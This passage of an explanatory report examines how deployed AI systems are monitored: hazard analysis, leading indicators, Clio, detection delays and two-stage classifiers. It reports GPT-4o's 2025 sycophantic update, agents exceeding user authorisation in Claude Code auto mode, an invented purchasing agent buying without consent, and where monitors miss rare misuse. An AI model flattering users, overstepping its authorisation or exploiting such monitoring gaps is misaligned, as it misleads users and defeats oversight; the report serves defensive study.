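Engineers can find a delay or a lost message by sending a test alert through the channel and timing it, as in the shop with the purchasing agent. The same test would not reveal that a signal measures the wrong thing, because a misleading figure can still arrive on time. To find that fault, someone would have to compare the signal with independent evidence, such as a security specialist's review of a sample of the changes that passed the tests.

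Carlucci and colleagues also link each type to the unsafe control actions it could cause. They connect four types to safety staff stopping an agent only after it has produced harmful output. Two are feedback faults, the delayed signal and the buried one. The third is a slow internal procedure. In the fourth, other automated systems have already picked up the harmful output, so stopping the agent no longer contains the damage. Of the four, faster alerts would address only the delayed signal.

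Companies also use AI to cope with the volume of feedback. One of the eight hazards in the paper is that automated components alone filter critical monitoring data before a human sees it. If one model flags sessions and another summarises them, safety staff may see only a faulty summary. The corresponding constraint is that people must have access to data that automated components alone have not filtered or interpreted. It is more practical to give staff the right to check the data behind a summary, and enough time to do so for a sample of cases, than to require them to read everything, which would bury important warnings again.

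The list is most useful as a guide to what to check when examining a real system. Carlucci and colleagues warn that using a language model may have skewed which scenarios they considered, and they describe the types as candidates rather than a complete list. They also decline to rank the types, because doing so would require incident histories and other data that developers have not published. The paper does not show how common any type, such as stale feedback, is at AI companies.

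### Misreading a good sample

Barrett and colleagues add two parts to the control loop, an actuator that carries out an action and a sensor that observes the result. For an AI system in use, they expect sensors to observe the model's behaviour or the system around the model. They consider techniques that inspect a model's internal workings more suitable for development. Both ordinary network faults and problems specific to AI can corrupt or delay the information a sensor returns.

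Barrett and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' chats and flags plans for bomb attacks. Human controllers check samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations, and compare the flags with what they learn from other sources. This design is sensible because staff who looked only at flags would rarely discover what the agent had missed. But in one scenario the paper describes, the controllers receive adequate samples, miscalculate the agent's error rate, and adjust the agent in the wrong direction or not at all.

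They don't explain how the miscalculation happens, but with invented figures it is easy to see one way. Suppose the agent reads 100,000 conversations and flags 1,000. Staff check 200 flagged conversations and find 100 false alarms, then check 200 unflagged ones and find a single missed threat. Comparing 100 mistakes with one, they might conclude that the agent flags too much and make it less sensitive. However, the two samples represent groups of very different sizes:

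- False alarms: 100/200 × 1,000 = 500
- Missed threats: 1/200 × 99,000 = 495

By this estimate, the agent misses about one threat for every false alarm it raises, and it catches only about half of the conversations it should flag. The estimate of missed threats is also very uncertain because it rests on a single missed threat in the sample. If the sample had contained none, the estimate would have been zero, and with two it would have been 990. The monitoring channel delivered accurate information in both cases, but the controllers also needed to know how to scale it up and how far to trust a count of one.

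Barrett and colleagues note that an AI system can supply information faster than a person can take it in. Controllers who cannot react in time have to predict what the system will do next, and their predictions may be poor. Testing and approval also delay any change the controllers decide to make to what the agent looks for, and the agent continues to miss threats under the old settings until the change takes effect.

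These scenarios come from a deliberately simple model of human controllers and one deployed AI system. Barrett and colleagues leave out layers of management, interactions between agents and the system's development. Their analysis can suggest where to look for missing feedback in a single control loop, but it cannot identify reports lost between departments.

### Gaps between teams

An earlier study came closer to real organisations. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three uses of AI and spoke to people involved in developing or using such systems. The first was a Dutch system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in premature babies. The second was a Canadian project to let an algorithm adjust insulin doses for people with diabetes. The third was artists' use of text-to-image models to make storyboards.

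Access varied across the three cases. For the sepsis system, the lead author met the developer and a data scientist once and otherwise relied mainly on a published paper. The insulin case involved monthly meetings over eight months with two researchers, one of whom had worked on such algorithms. The image generation case drew on eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, but it described such platforms in general rather than a particular company's.

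Across the cases, a common cause of loss scenarios was a missing feedback loop between teams responsible for different stages of development. For example, people who build an image model often use a dataset that others collected and processed at another time. If the builders discover that the data cause harmful outputs, they have no established way to tell the people who assembled the dataset. Rismani and colleagues also found no feedback loop between the data scientist and the analyst responsible for setting the dataset's safety requirements. They interpreted this as a sign that the training data lacked quality control and might need formal approval.

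Breaks like these are hard to find by testing the finished model. In the sepsis case, an audit might show that the alert is acceptably accurate, but a doctor may still order the wrong test because the alert lacks the information needed to understand why it sounded and act on it. Rismani and colleagues suggest tracing a harm back through the control structure to see whether it began with the data, the model, its use, or a combination of these.

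The analyses of the three cases do not count the missing feedback loops or estimate how much harm each one caused. The lead author carried out the analyses, and experts and co-authors checked them. None of the cases involved an AI agent of the kind that now writes much of the code at leading developers. The analyses are still useful as history because they show that feedback between teams was breaking down in much simpler systems.

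Adding a monitor does not necessarily repair such a break, as Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) found with their own design in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help analyse an app that recommends hiking trails, modelled on an existing assistant inside ChatGPT. GPT-4o listed 1,159 hazards, which the researchers merged into 50. One was that the app had no central place for monitoring its performance and users' feedback, so they added a dashboard with automatic alerts.

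When Hong and colleagues applied the later steps of STPA to their first version of the new design, they judged it naive. Nothing ensured that an operator regularly looked at the dashboard, recognised a problem or kept reading the alerts when there were too many. They had provided the signal without making anyone responsible for responding to it. The example is small and partly hypothetical, but it shows the value of analysing the monitoring as well as the system being monitored.

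### Reading the gaps from outside

Carlucci and colleagues say that a gap in the public documents does not prove a gap inside a company. A company may have someone who can pause a model, knows when to do it and receives good, regular reports, but not disclose this publicly. It may also have reasons to withhold such details, since a precise account of what it monitors could help someone avoid detection.

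People outside the company, though, lose feedback when reports are not published, because a regulator or deployer cannot use a report that circulates only among executives. This matters most for the catastrophic risk assessments and their quarterly summaries, which correspond to legal duties in California, so outsiders should be able to verify them. The STECA findings are strong evidence that outside controllers lack information, but much weaker evidence that executives do.

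The public documents could also make a company look better informed than it is, because they describe how work should happen. The person meant to read an alert, for example, may not read it. Combining documents from several companies can hide gaps too, because the generic developer has a person responsible for a decision if any one company names one. Any particular company could therefore have more or fewer gaps than the analysis found.

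Only an analysis with inside access could settle this, and no published one covering a leading developer's AI models has been found. Google has both the access and experience with STPA, but its published examples described earlier concern services such as Maps. On a much smaller scale, *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool for hazard analysis that its own writers built. The hazards it identifies include a call to the language model that the tool never logs and a report that the tool emails while validation errors remain unresolved. Outsiders reading a description of the tool would have struggled to find either. The example also shows that using a language model to search for missing feedback creates new feedback problems.

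People who know an organisation can contribute to an STPA without becoming experts in the method. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), participants mapped how organisations govern their algorithms, and the researchers used this input in a full STPA. An AI company could divide the work the same way, with engineers and safety staff drawing the control loops they actually use and a trained analyst looking for unsafe control actions.

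Mylius proposes a small trial inside an AI developer. One or two people would choose a single threat, map the control structure by interviewing staff, and compare the resulting scenarios with the risks the company already knows about. They would record the hours spent so that managers could weigh that time against anything new they found. Mylius estimates that someone with a background in system safety could learn enough of the method within a few weeks.

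Carlucci and colleagues suggest that companies publish combined or redacted indicators and give the complete operational data to a designated auditor in confidence. The auditor could then check whether a working feedback channel informs a decision that looks uninformed from outside, without the company having to reveal publicly where its monitoring is weakest.

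## What should monitoring measure?

An auditor with full access to a company's monitoring data could still find that the company is measuring the wrong thing. Suppose a hazard analysis has established that an executive needs to know when a safeguard stops working, and the company counts the requests that the safeguard blocks. If the count falls one month, the executive can't tell whether the safeguard is failing or fewer people are attempting misuse, and so doesn't know whether to act.

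Collecting more metrics does not solve this. NASA's Space Shuttle programme was gathering 600 metrics a month shortly before it lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003. None of them helped predict the loss or show that the programme was drifting towards greater risk, according to Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*. The petrochemical industry has spent decades looking for warning signs that would apply at any plant, such as a backlog of maintenance or a rise in small leaks, and she sees little progress there either. She proposes deriving the measurements from the assumptions that make a particular system safe.

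### What would show an assumption false?

Leveson's leading indicators should reveal a failed assumption before it leads to harm. Some assumptions are wrong from the start. Others fail because people operate the system differently from how its designers expected, or because something changes later, as the catalyst did at Moerdijk.

Sometimes it is clear from the assumption what to measure. Leveson and Thomas take their examples from TCAS, which warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend to avoid a collision. Its designers required it to handle 24 aircraft within five nautical miles because they assumed traffic would get no denser than that for 20 years. Checking this assumption requires counting the aircraft within that distance.

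Other assumptions are about people. TCAS's designers assumed that pilots would obey it even if an air traffic controller told them otherwise, and that airlines would train them to do so. Safe operation also depended on two controllers being on duty. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. For a long time, the airline involved had not trained its pilots this way, and the Swiss control centre handling the flights had been breaking the two-controller rule at night. Apparently nobody was checking the training. Checking the duty roster and the training syllabus would have revealed both problems before the collision, without any new sensor.

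For every indicator, Leveson and Thomas want a written record of the assumption behind it, how and when someone will check that assumption, and what to do if it proves false. They advise choosing the action in advance, because people tend to explain away a warning that conflicts with their other goals. They also say an independent group may need to do the checking. The chemical plant at Bhopal, India, site of the 1984 toxic gas disaster, shows why. As Leveson recounts, the plant switched off the refrigeration unit that kept the chemical cool, and then raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound. The alarm could no longer give early warning of the danger created by switching off the refrigeration.

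Engineers can avoid constantly checking a long list of assumptions by enforcing many of them by design, for instance with a device that makes an unsafe sequence of steps impossible. Others need a check only after an event that the designers name in advance, which Leveson calls a signpost. For an AI system, a new model version or a new permission would be a natural signpost. Engineers then need audits, surveys and automatic measurements to catch unplanned changes.

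Leveson puts an assumption on the list if it could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, and does not ask for a probability. She distrusts such estimates, with some reason. Boeing estimated that a certain battery failure on its 787 airliner would happen once in 10 million flight hours, and two happened in the first 52,000. But almost any assumption about a chatbot with millions of users could plausibly fail, so her test excludes very little, and a small team would still have to choose among them, probably by how bad the result would be. The assumption that mattered is also much easier to pick out after an accident than before one, and Leveson concedes that people often perceive the early signals only as noise.

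### An AI assumption worked through

Suppose an AI company's engineers review every change that a coding agent makes to the company's software, and the safety design assumes that they stop at least 80% of serious faults (an invented figure). This may have been true when the company tested it, but may become false as the agent's good record makes the reviewers less careful.

The company could count incidents caused by changes that a reviewer approved, but only after the harm has occurred. It could also measure how long reviewers spend on each change. That figure is easy to collect and available before any harm occurs, but it is a poor measure of attention, because some engineers read quickly and well and others leave a page open while they do something else. A more direct check is for an audit team to slip 25 faulty changes in among the agent's ordinary ones each month and count how many the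 reviewers stop. An automatic block keeps any of the planted changes from reaching the live software. If reviewers stop 23 in January, 22 in February and 17 in March, the rate has fallen from 92% to 68%, which casts doubt on the assumption that reviewers stop faulty changes.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Reviewers stop at least 80% of serious faults in the agent's changes |
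| Evidence against it | Reviewers stop fewer than 20 of 25 planted faults |
| Earlier hint | Median review time per 100 lines falls to half of what it was when the company first tested its reviewers |
| Who checks | An audit team that does not report to the engineering manager |
| When | Monthly, and after any new model version, new permission or sharp rise in changes per reviewer |
| Action | A second engineer reviews every security-related change until the figure recovers |

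With only 25 planted faults, chance can easily move the result by two, so the company also has to decide how much uncertainty it will tolerate. The indicator also depends on the planted faults resembling the real ones. If a new version of the agent makes a different kind of mistake, reviewers could keep catching the old kind every month and miss the new one.

The UL 4600 standard for autonomous vehicles has a similar requirement. A developer writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe for a stated use. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that the standard also requires safety performance indicators. Each indicator compares measurements taken during the vehicle's life with a threshold and is linked to a claim in the safety case. If the measurements cross the threshold, the claim no longer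 has support, and the developer must find out whether the argument or the vehicle is at fault.

A claim about detecting pedestrians, for example, might depend on each sensor missing very few of them. Nobody records the true number of pedestrians on a public road, but the developer can count how often one sensor misses a person the others detect. The planted-fault test would also fit this scheme, with "reviewers stop at least 80% of serious faults" as the claim.

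UL 4600 is stricter than Leveson because it requires each indicator to have a measured value and a threshold. Her indicators can include an audit finding or news of an explosion at a sister plant. The standard also allows indicators measured after harm has occurred, such as a collision rate, because a safety case may make claims about collisions. Its main advantage for an AI developer would be that anyone reading the safety case could look for claims that have no indicator. This check would not reveal hazards that the safety case left out, so the method still relies on a good hazard analysis.

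### What different signals can show

Once a company knows which assumption it wants to test, it has to find a signal that bears on it. Deployed AI systems offer several:

| Signal | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Automated classifiers on conversations | How often a known kind of problem appears across all traffic | Problems that nobody defined in advance |
| Samples read by people | Unexpected problems, and whether automated flags are right | Rare problems, unless the sample is very large |
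| Agents' action logs | What an agent did, and in what order | Whether the user wanted it |
| User ratings and complaints | What users noticed and minded | Harm that users do not notice, or enjoy |
| Aggregate usage analysis | New uses, and patterns across many accounts | Single cases, and users' intentions |
| Repeated evaluations | Whether the model's answers have changed | What people do with the answers |
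| Measures of real-world effects | Whether losses are happening | Early warning and, usually, the cause |

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, describes the practical difficulties with these signals, drawing on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025. A recurring complaint is the lack of ground truth, meaning a reliable record of what the right answer was. In live use, such records often come late, are expensive or do not exist. Without them, nobody can know how well an automated monitor works. People can supply some of these records by reading samples, but this is slow, intrudes on users' privacy and can expose staff to distressing material.

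Action logs avoid part of this problem, because a log that shows a deleted file needs little interpretation. But they don't record the purpose of an action. The invented shop's logs would list every purchase without showing whether the user had agreed to it. Logs are also spread across the many machines and services that an agent uses, and Rao and colleagues note that delays between these systems can make it impossible to record the state of several agents at one moment.

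User feedback can show whether people were satisfied, but only some people give it. One workshop participant warned that users ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Feedback can also be biased the other way, because users may rate bad advice highly if it flatters them. In health care, where wrong reassurance can be dangerous, complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own, according to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026).

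Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, most of them Google staff, propose a framework that continues three kinds of evaluation after launch: benchmarks with fixed answers, AI graders that score free-text replies against written criteria, and expert review. Real questions often differ greatly from those in test sets, and users change what they ask as they gain experience. To detect such changes, a developer could run a fixed set of questions every week and also grade a sample of live replies. If the live scores fall while the fixed ones hold steady, people are most likely using the system in a new way. If both fall, the model, its settings or the grader has probably changed. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues do not report how many problems their framework has caught in use.

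None of these signals shows what happens after the conversation. A health service could compare patients' outcomes before and after it adopted a chatbot, which would come closest to measuring the loss it wants to prevent. But the comparison might take years, and many other things would have changed by then. Some harms would also be spread so thinly over thousands of people that no single case would look like an incident.

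### Patterns across many conversations

A developer may also want to discover uses and abuses that nobody thought to look for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Clio, a tool Anthropic built for this purpose. A language model summarises each conversation, for instance by the task the user requested, and leaves out private details. Clio converts each summary into a list of numbers, with similar summaries getting similar numbers, and uses these to group the summaries. A model then writes a title and description for each group. Repeating the process arranges thousands of groups under a few dozen headings, which analysts can browse.

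In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. An analysis of 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Real conversations are probably harder to sort than ones a model wrote to fit a list of topics. Tamkin and colleagues treat Clio's output as leads that need further investigation.

One such lead was a large group of conversations in which users of many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a classifier that read them one at a time would have had nothing to flag. Investigators concluded that the accounts were being used together to abuse the service and removed them. Anthropic also ran Clio after releasing a model in October 2024 that could operate a computer, because it did not expect to have foreseen every risk.

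Clio can also check other monitors. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model score how concerning conversations were, then compared each group's average score with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers had often flagged requests for help with a CV, perhaps because CVs contain many personal details, and Dungeons & Dragons players' discussions of their monsters' combat statistics. The classifiers had also missed a lot of sexually explicit material. Because the comparison assumes the Claude model's scores are correct, it can't reveal mistakes that the model and the classifiers share. It also doesn't show that users received anything harmful, since the model they were talking to may have refused.

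Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it is of little use for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Privacy protections add to this limitation in Anthropic's general studies of use. Anthropic discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any description that still contains private information. The safety team works without these two protections and can trace results to individual accounts, although only a few authorised staff may see those results. Published findings from Clio therefore leave out detail that investigators can see.

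Even the blurred version may leak. By the account in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026), the study *CLIOPATRA* (2026) showed that an attacker who adds conversations to the data can get past Clio's privacy layers and expose information from another user's conversation. Clio's successors therefore aim for differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the published result barely depends on any single conversation. If D and D′ are two sets of conversations that differ by one, M is the analysis and E is any set of possible results, the guarantee is:

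Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

Here ε limits how much one conversation can change the probability of any result, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε at 0.1 and δ close to zero, one conversation can raise that probability by at most about a tenth of its value.

*Urania* (2025) combined this guarantee with Clio's method of grouping summaries by similarity. Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) found in *Calliope* that Urania produces too few groups and describes them badly when the privacy setting is strict. In their own system, from Google, a model chooses keywords for each conversation. A program counts the conversations that contain each keyword, adds random noise to the counts, and discards every keyword whose noisy count is too low. A model then proposes topics from the remaining keywords and sorts the summaries into them. Under strict privacy, the topics become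 coarser but still make sense.

That is an advantage for studying ordinary use but a danger for safety monitoring. The method removes rare keywords because they might identify someone, but they are also the most likely sign of rare misuse. In the extreme case, no keywords survive and the model proposes topics from its general knowledge. The safety team would then receive a plausible list of topics that was not based on what its users had been doing, though the estimated size of each topic would still carry some information. Cohen and colleagues tested how well their system sorts and names topics, not how well it finds abuse.

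### Checking for blind spots

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, each with a question. A team can use them to look for assumptions it has forgotten. Here they are applied to the shopping agent, with invented signals:

| Category | Question for the shop | Possible signal |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the agent still buy only what users agreed to? | "I did not order this" reports, by version |
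| Operational | Do receipts arrive, with a working button? | Monthly test purchases |
| Human factors | Do users understand what they are agreeing to? | Interviews with a sample of recent buyers |
| Security | Is anyone using the agent to spend other people's money? | Purchases from hijacked accounts |
| Compliance | Does the shop refund people within the legal deadline? | Days from report to refund |
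| Large-scale impacts | Does the agent lead people to spend more than they can afford? | Late payments, compared with those of other customers |

The monitoring requirement drawn from the shop's hazard analysis covered only the top two rows. That may be the right choice, since the analysis began with unauthorised purchases, but the shop would be choosing not to monitor the other rows. The categories do not show which row matters most. A company that filled every row with figures could still get no warning, as happened at NASA, which had hundreds of metrics.

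Good measurement methods do not yet exist for several rows. Workshop participants and papers reported that monitoring of functionality lacks agreed baselines, thresholds for when a deviation should trigger action, and ways to detect gradual decline. One participant said that people ignore the uncertainty in their measurements. For large-scale impacts, there is no settled way to measure benefit to people, and incident records capture diffuse harm poorly. Human factors have the longest list of problems, including how to learn who users are, what they intend, and how they change their behaviour, without identifying them. They also took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published research, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign of neglect. These are informed opinions about where methods are weak, and the publication does not measure how often monitoring fails as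 a result.

The workshop participants asked how to monitor sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The workshops took place in April and May 2025, when OpenAI was discovering that its release process did not measure sycophancy.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

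Most signals before the release had looked good. The model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including tests of its behaviour. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The people who tried the update seemed to like it.

The warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model before release. Some said this model's behaviour felt slightly off. They had not been told to look for sycophancy specifically, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable figures than to the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

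OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But none of this work had become a required pre-release test. The general safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, while the sycophancy problem arose with users who had done nothing wrong.

The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it appeared. During training, a program scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more of those that score well. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy. Because users' approval was used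 both to train the model and to test it, the A/B test was unlikely to reveal a problem if approval was rewarding flattery.

For two days after the release, staff watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. OpenAI does not specify which signal convinced them. Late that night, to reduce the harm, they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

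In Leveson's terms, the release process assumed that an answer users like is an answer that serves them. OpenAI came close to saying this in its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it admitted to having focused too much on short-term feedback. A simple indicator could have tested the assumption. The developer writes pairs of conversations in which users hold opposite views on the same question, and counts how often the model agrees with both. This needs no user data and works before and after a release. OpenAI's staff had already identified the risk this test would have measured, although the test itself is easy to propose in hindsight.

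In April and May 2025, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when it used feedback. It said it would consider an optional trial phase in which users could comment on a model before its release, and would explain the known limitations of each update. It also said that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even if the A/B test looked good. These statements of intent do not establish what the company did later.

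The new tests should help catch sycophancy if it returns. For faults that nobody has yet thought to test for, OpenAI's promise to take expert testers' impressions seriously is more valuable, since those impressions were the only signal before the release that correctly suggested a problem. OpenAI committed to blocking launches on such evidence, but did not say how many testers would have to be uneasy, or how uneasy they would have to be.

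## How quickly can monitoring detect a problem?

The updated GPT-4o routinely flattered users, and ChatGPT had so many users that evidence of the problem built up within two days. A rarer fault takes longer to find, especially if monitoring covers only part of the traffic.

To see how much longer, suppose the invented shop with the purchasing agent has grown tenfold, to 1 million sessions a day. The old version of its agent would make 10 unauthorised purchases a day, and the new version makes 100, or 1 in every 10,000 sessions. The shop runs an automated monitor that reads sessions and flags purchases the user had not agreed to, instead of waiting for users to complain.

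### The wait for a first detection

Let p be the fault rate, s the share of sessions that the monitor reads, and r its recall, the share of real problems that it flags. A single session leads to a detection with probability p·s·r. The chance of at least one detection in n sessions is:

1 − (1 − p·s·r)^n

The part in brackets is the chance that one session yields no detection. Raising it to the power n gives the chance that n sessions in a row yield none.

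If the monitor reads 1% of sessions with a recall of 80%, p·s·r is 0.0001 × 0.01 × 0.8, or 8 in 10 million. To be 95% sure of at least one detection, the shop needs about 3.7 million sessions, which takes 3.7 days. The agent makes about 370 unauthorised purchases in that time. If the monitor reads every session, the shop needs only about 37,000 sessions, which takes 54 minutes, and the agent makes about four unauthorised purchases.

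For 95% confidence, n is close to 3 divided by p·s·r, so doubling any of the three numbers halves the wait. But recall can't rise above 100%, and even a perfect monitor on the same 1% of sessions would need three days. Coverage has more room to grow, and it matters most for rare faults. A fault that occurred once a day would take just over a year to surface at 1% coverage, and less than four days at full coverage. Monitoring a small sample is therefore a reasonable way to find common faults, but it works poorly for rare, severe ones.

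### False alarms and the people who check them

The 54-minute figure holds only if someone recognises the real alarm when it arrives. Suppose the monitor has a false positive rate of 0.1%, meaning it wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless sessions. Almost all of the million daily sessions are harmless, so the monitor raises about 1,000 false alarms a day. It also flags 80 of the 100 bad purchases, so only 80 of the 1,080 alarms, about 7%, are real.

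About 45 alarms arrive every hour. If a reviewer needs five minutes to check each one, they can clear 12 an hour. Checking every alarm then takes 90 hours a day, enough work for 11 or 12 full-time employees.

Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, and it arises even with a good monitor because the fault is rare. If one session in ten contained an unauthorised purchase, the same monitor would produce about 80,000 real alarms and 900 false ones, so reviewers could trust nearly every alarm. At the shop's actual fault rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 12,500 for half the alarms to be real.

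The shop can learn that it has a problem by checking only a sample of its alarms. Reviewers who checked a random tenth would spend nine hours a day and confirm about eight real cases, enough to show that the agent buys without consent. But they would miss about 72 other real cases among the unchecked alarms, and those users would have to notice the charges themselves.

### Filtering in two stages

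A common way to reduce the load is to have a monitor that uses little compute check everything and a more careful one check only what the first flags. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports measurements for this design. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, may carry out an action. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage reasons about the same material at length.

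Adding the second stage reduced the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees. It also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Anthropic's second stage therefore removed about 95% of the false alarms and kept about 89% of the real ones. A second stage that did equally well at the shop would leave 47 false alarms and 71 real ones a day. Three in five alarms would be real, and checking them would take about ten hours instead of 90. But recall would fall from 80% to 71%, so monitoring would miss nine more purchases a day.

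In two-stage monitoring, the second stage cannot catch a problem that the first stage fails to forward, so a weak first stage limits the whole system. *Escalate or Close* (2026) examines this for web security, where a fast model selects which requests need a closer look. Screening ten million requests a day would cost about $93,000 a year with one fast model and $614,000 with another. To save money, the experiments placed an even cheaper filter in front of the $93,000 model and forwarded only the 20% of traffic that looked most suspicious. Without a filter, that model escalated 99% of attacks from a family missing from the training data. It escalated 79% with one filter in front and 19% with a simpler one.

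A set of rules developed without training on any attacks did better as a first stage, and the system still escalated 97% of that family. Filters trained on known attacks may have ranked unfamiliar ones too low. But the rules did not work well on all attacks. On a collection of recent attacks, the system with the rules escalated 73%, compared with 98% for the fast model alone. A developer should therefore test the first stage on problems unlike those it was built to find.

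Some designs instead send borderline cases to the second stage. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, so it needs very little compute. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a probe decides the cases with clearly high or low scores and passes those between two thresholds to a language model. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) similarly forwards the cases closest to the median score, then averages the two monitors' scores. The language model can then catch a borderline case that a strict filter would have dropped, but it can't correct the probe's confident errors, because those cases are never forwarded.

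### Noticing that the rate has changed

The old version made ten unauthorised purchases a day, so one confirmed purchase by the new version doesn't show that it is worse. To find out whether it is, the shop has to detect a change in the rate. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that how to detect such changes should be a central question for anyone running a language model.

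The classic method is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which goes back to a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page. It adds up small pieces of evidence that would mean little individually. Suppose the shop counts confirmed cases every day, expects 10, and wants to know if the rate has risen to 12. If x is today's count, the score is:

today's score = max(0, yesterday's score + x·ln(12/10) − 2)

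Each case adds ln(12/10), or about 0.18, to the score, and the test subtracts 2 a day for the extra cases that the higher rate would produce. The score falls by 0.18 on a normal day with 10 cases and rises by 0.19 on a day with 12. It can't go below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't hide a later rise.

The test raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. A threshold of ln 1000, about 6.9, guarantees an average of at least 1,000 observations between false alarms, by a standard result restated in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026). For daily counts, that is nearly three years. Dividing the threshold by the average daily gain gives the approximate delay:

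| Bad purchases a day after the change | Average gain in score per day | Time to alarm | Extra purchases by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.19 | 37 days | About 74 |
| 14 | 0.55 | 13 days | About 50 |
| 20 | 1.65 | 4 to 5 days | 40 to 50 |
| 100 | 16.2 | Within a day | Up to 90 |

A small rise can therefore do about as much damage before detection as a large one. Detecting even smaller changes quickly becomes impractical. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026), which uses CUSUM to monitor companies that run language models for others, notes that the detection delay grows with the inverse square of the change. Halving the change roughly quadruples the delay. A test tuned to a rise from 10 to 11 bad purchases a day would need about 143 days to detect it.

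Mathematicians have proved lower limits on the delay for a given false-alarm rate, and CUSUM comes close to them, so a better test would not shorten the delay much. Better data can shorten it a great deal. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies CUSUM within a single answer to detect when a model starts inventing things. At the same false-alarm rate, a CUSUM with a learned score needed 11 to 13 tokens (words or parts of words) for the cases it caught, while a simpler detector needed 31.

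The table assumes that the shop counts every case perfectly. If it counted the first monitor's unchecked alarms instead, the new version would raise the daily total from about 1,008 to 1,080, and a CUSUM tuned to that rise would need almost three days to detect it. The smaller rise, from 10 bad purchases to 12, would add fewer than two alarms a day to about a thousand, and the test would need about 15 years to detect it. Long before then, any slight change in the false positive rate would hide the rise. Checking alarms before counting them takes a lot of work, but it makes the count far more informative.

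### Tests that allow constant checking

Many teams would more likely use an ordinary significance test, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. That figure applies to a single test planned in advance. If a team ran such a test on fresh data every day for 30 days and nothing had changed, it would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm.

Recent work replaces these tests with anytime-valid ones, whose limit on false alarms holds however often someone checks the results and whenever they stop. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) explains the idea as a bet. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The bets must never leave the bettor in debt, and must make no money on average if the claim is true. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of the wealth ever reaching 1/α to α when nothing has changed.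 For a 5% limit, the test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

The CUSUM score is closely related, since it is the logarithm of a bettor's wealth, topped up to one whenever it falls below one. A bet that starts once has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which suits a limited question, such as whether an update has made answers worse. CUSUM suits monitoring with no planned end because it restarts the bet at each top-up and so can catch a change on any date. The restarts also mean that it will eventually raise a false alarm, and it guarantees only a long average wait before the first one.

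*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses the second kind to look for changes that nobody specified in advance. After each observation, the monitor makes a new estimate of what has changed and bets on it. It compares incoming text or images with a small set collected before monitoring began. In the paper's experiments, a set of 30 examples was enough to keep false alarms under control, but the guarantee on false alarms holds only as the set grows large, and it assumes that observations are independent.

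In one experiment, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience rose from 52% to 88%. The fastest practical monitor used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the reviews, and soon identified the one about ambience. A fixed monitor already set to track ambience was slow, apparently because the example texts used to define that target described it poorly.

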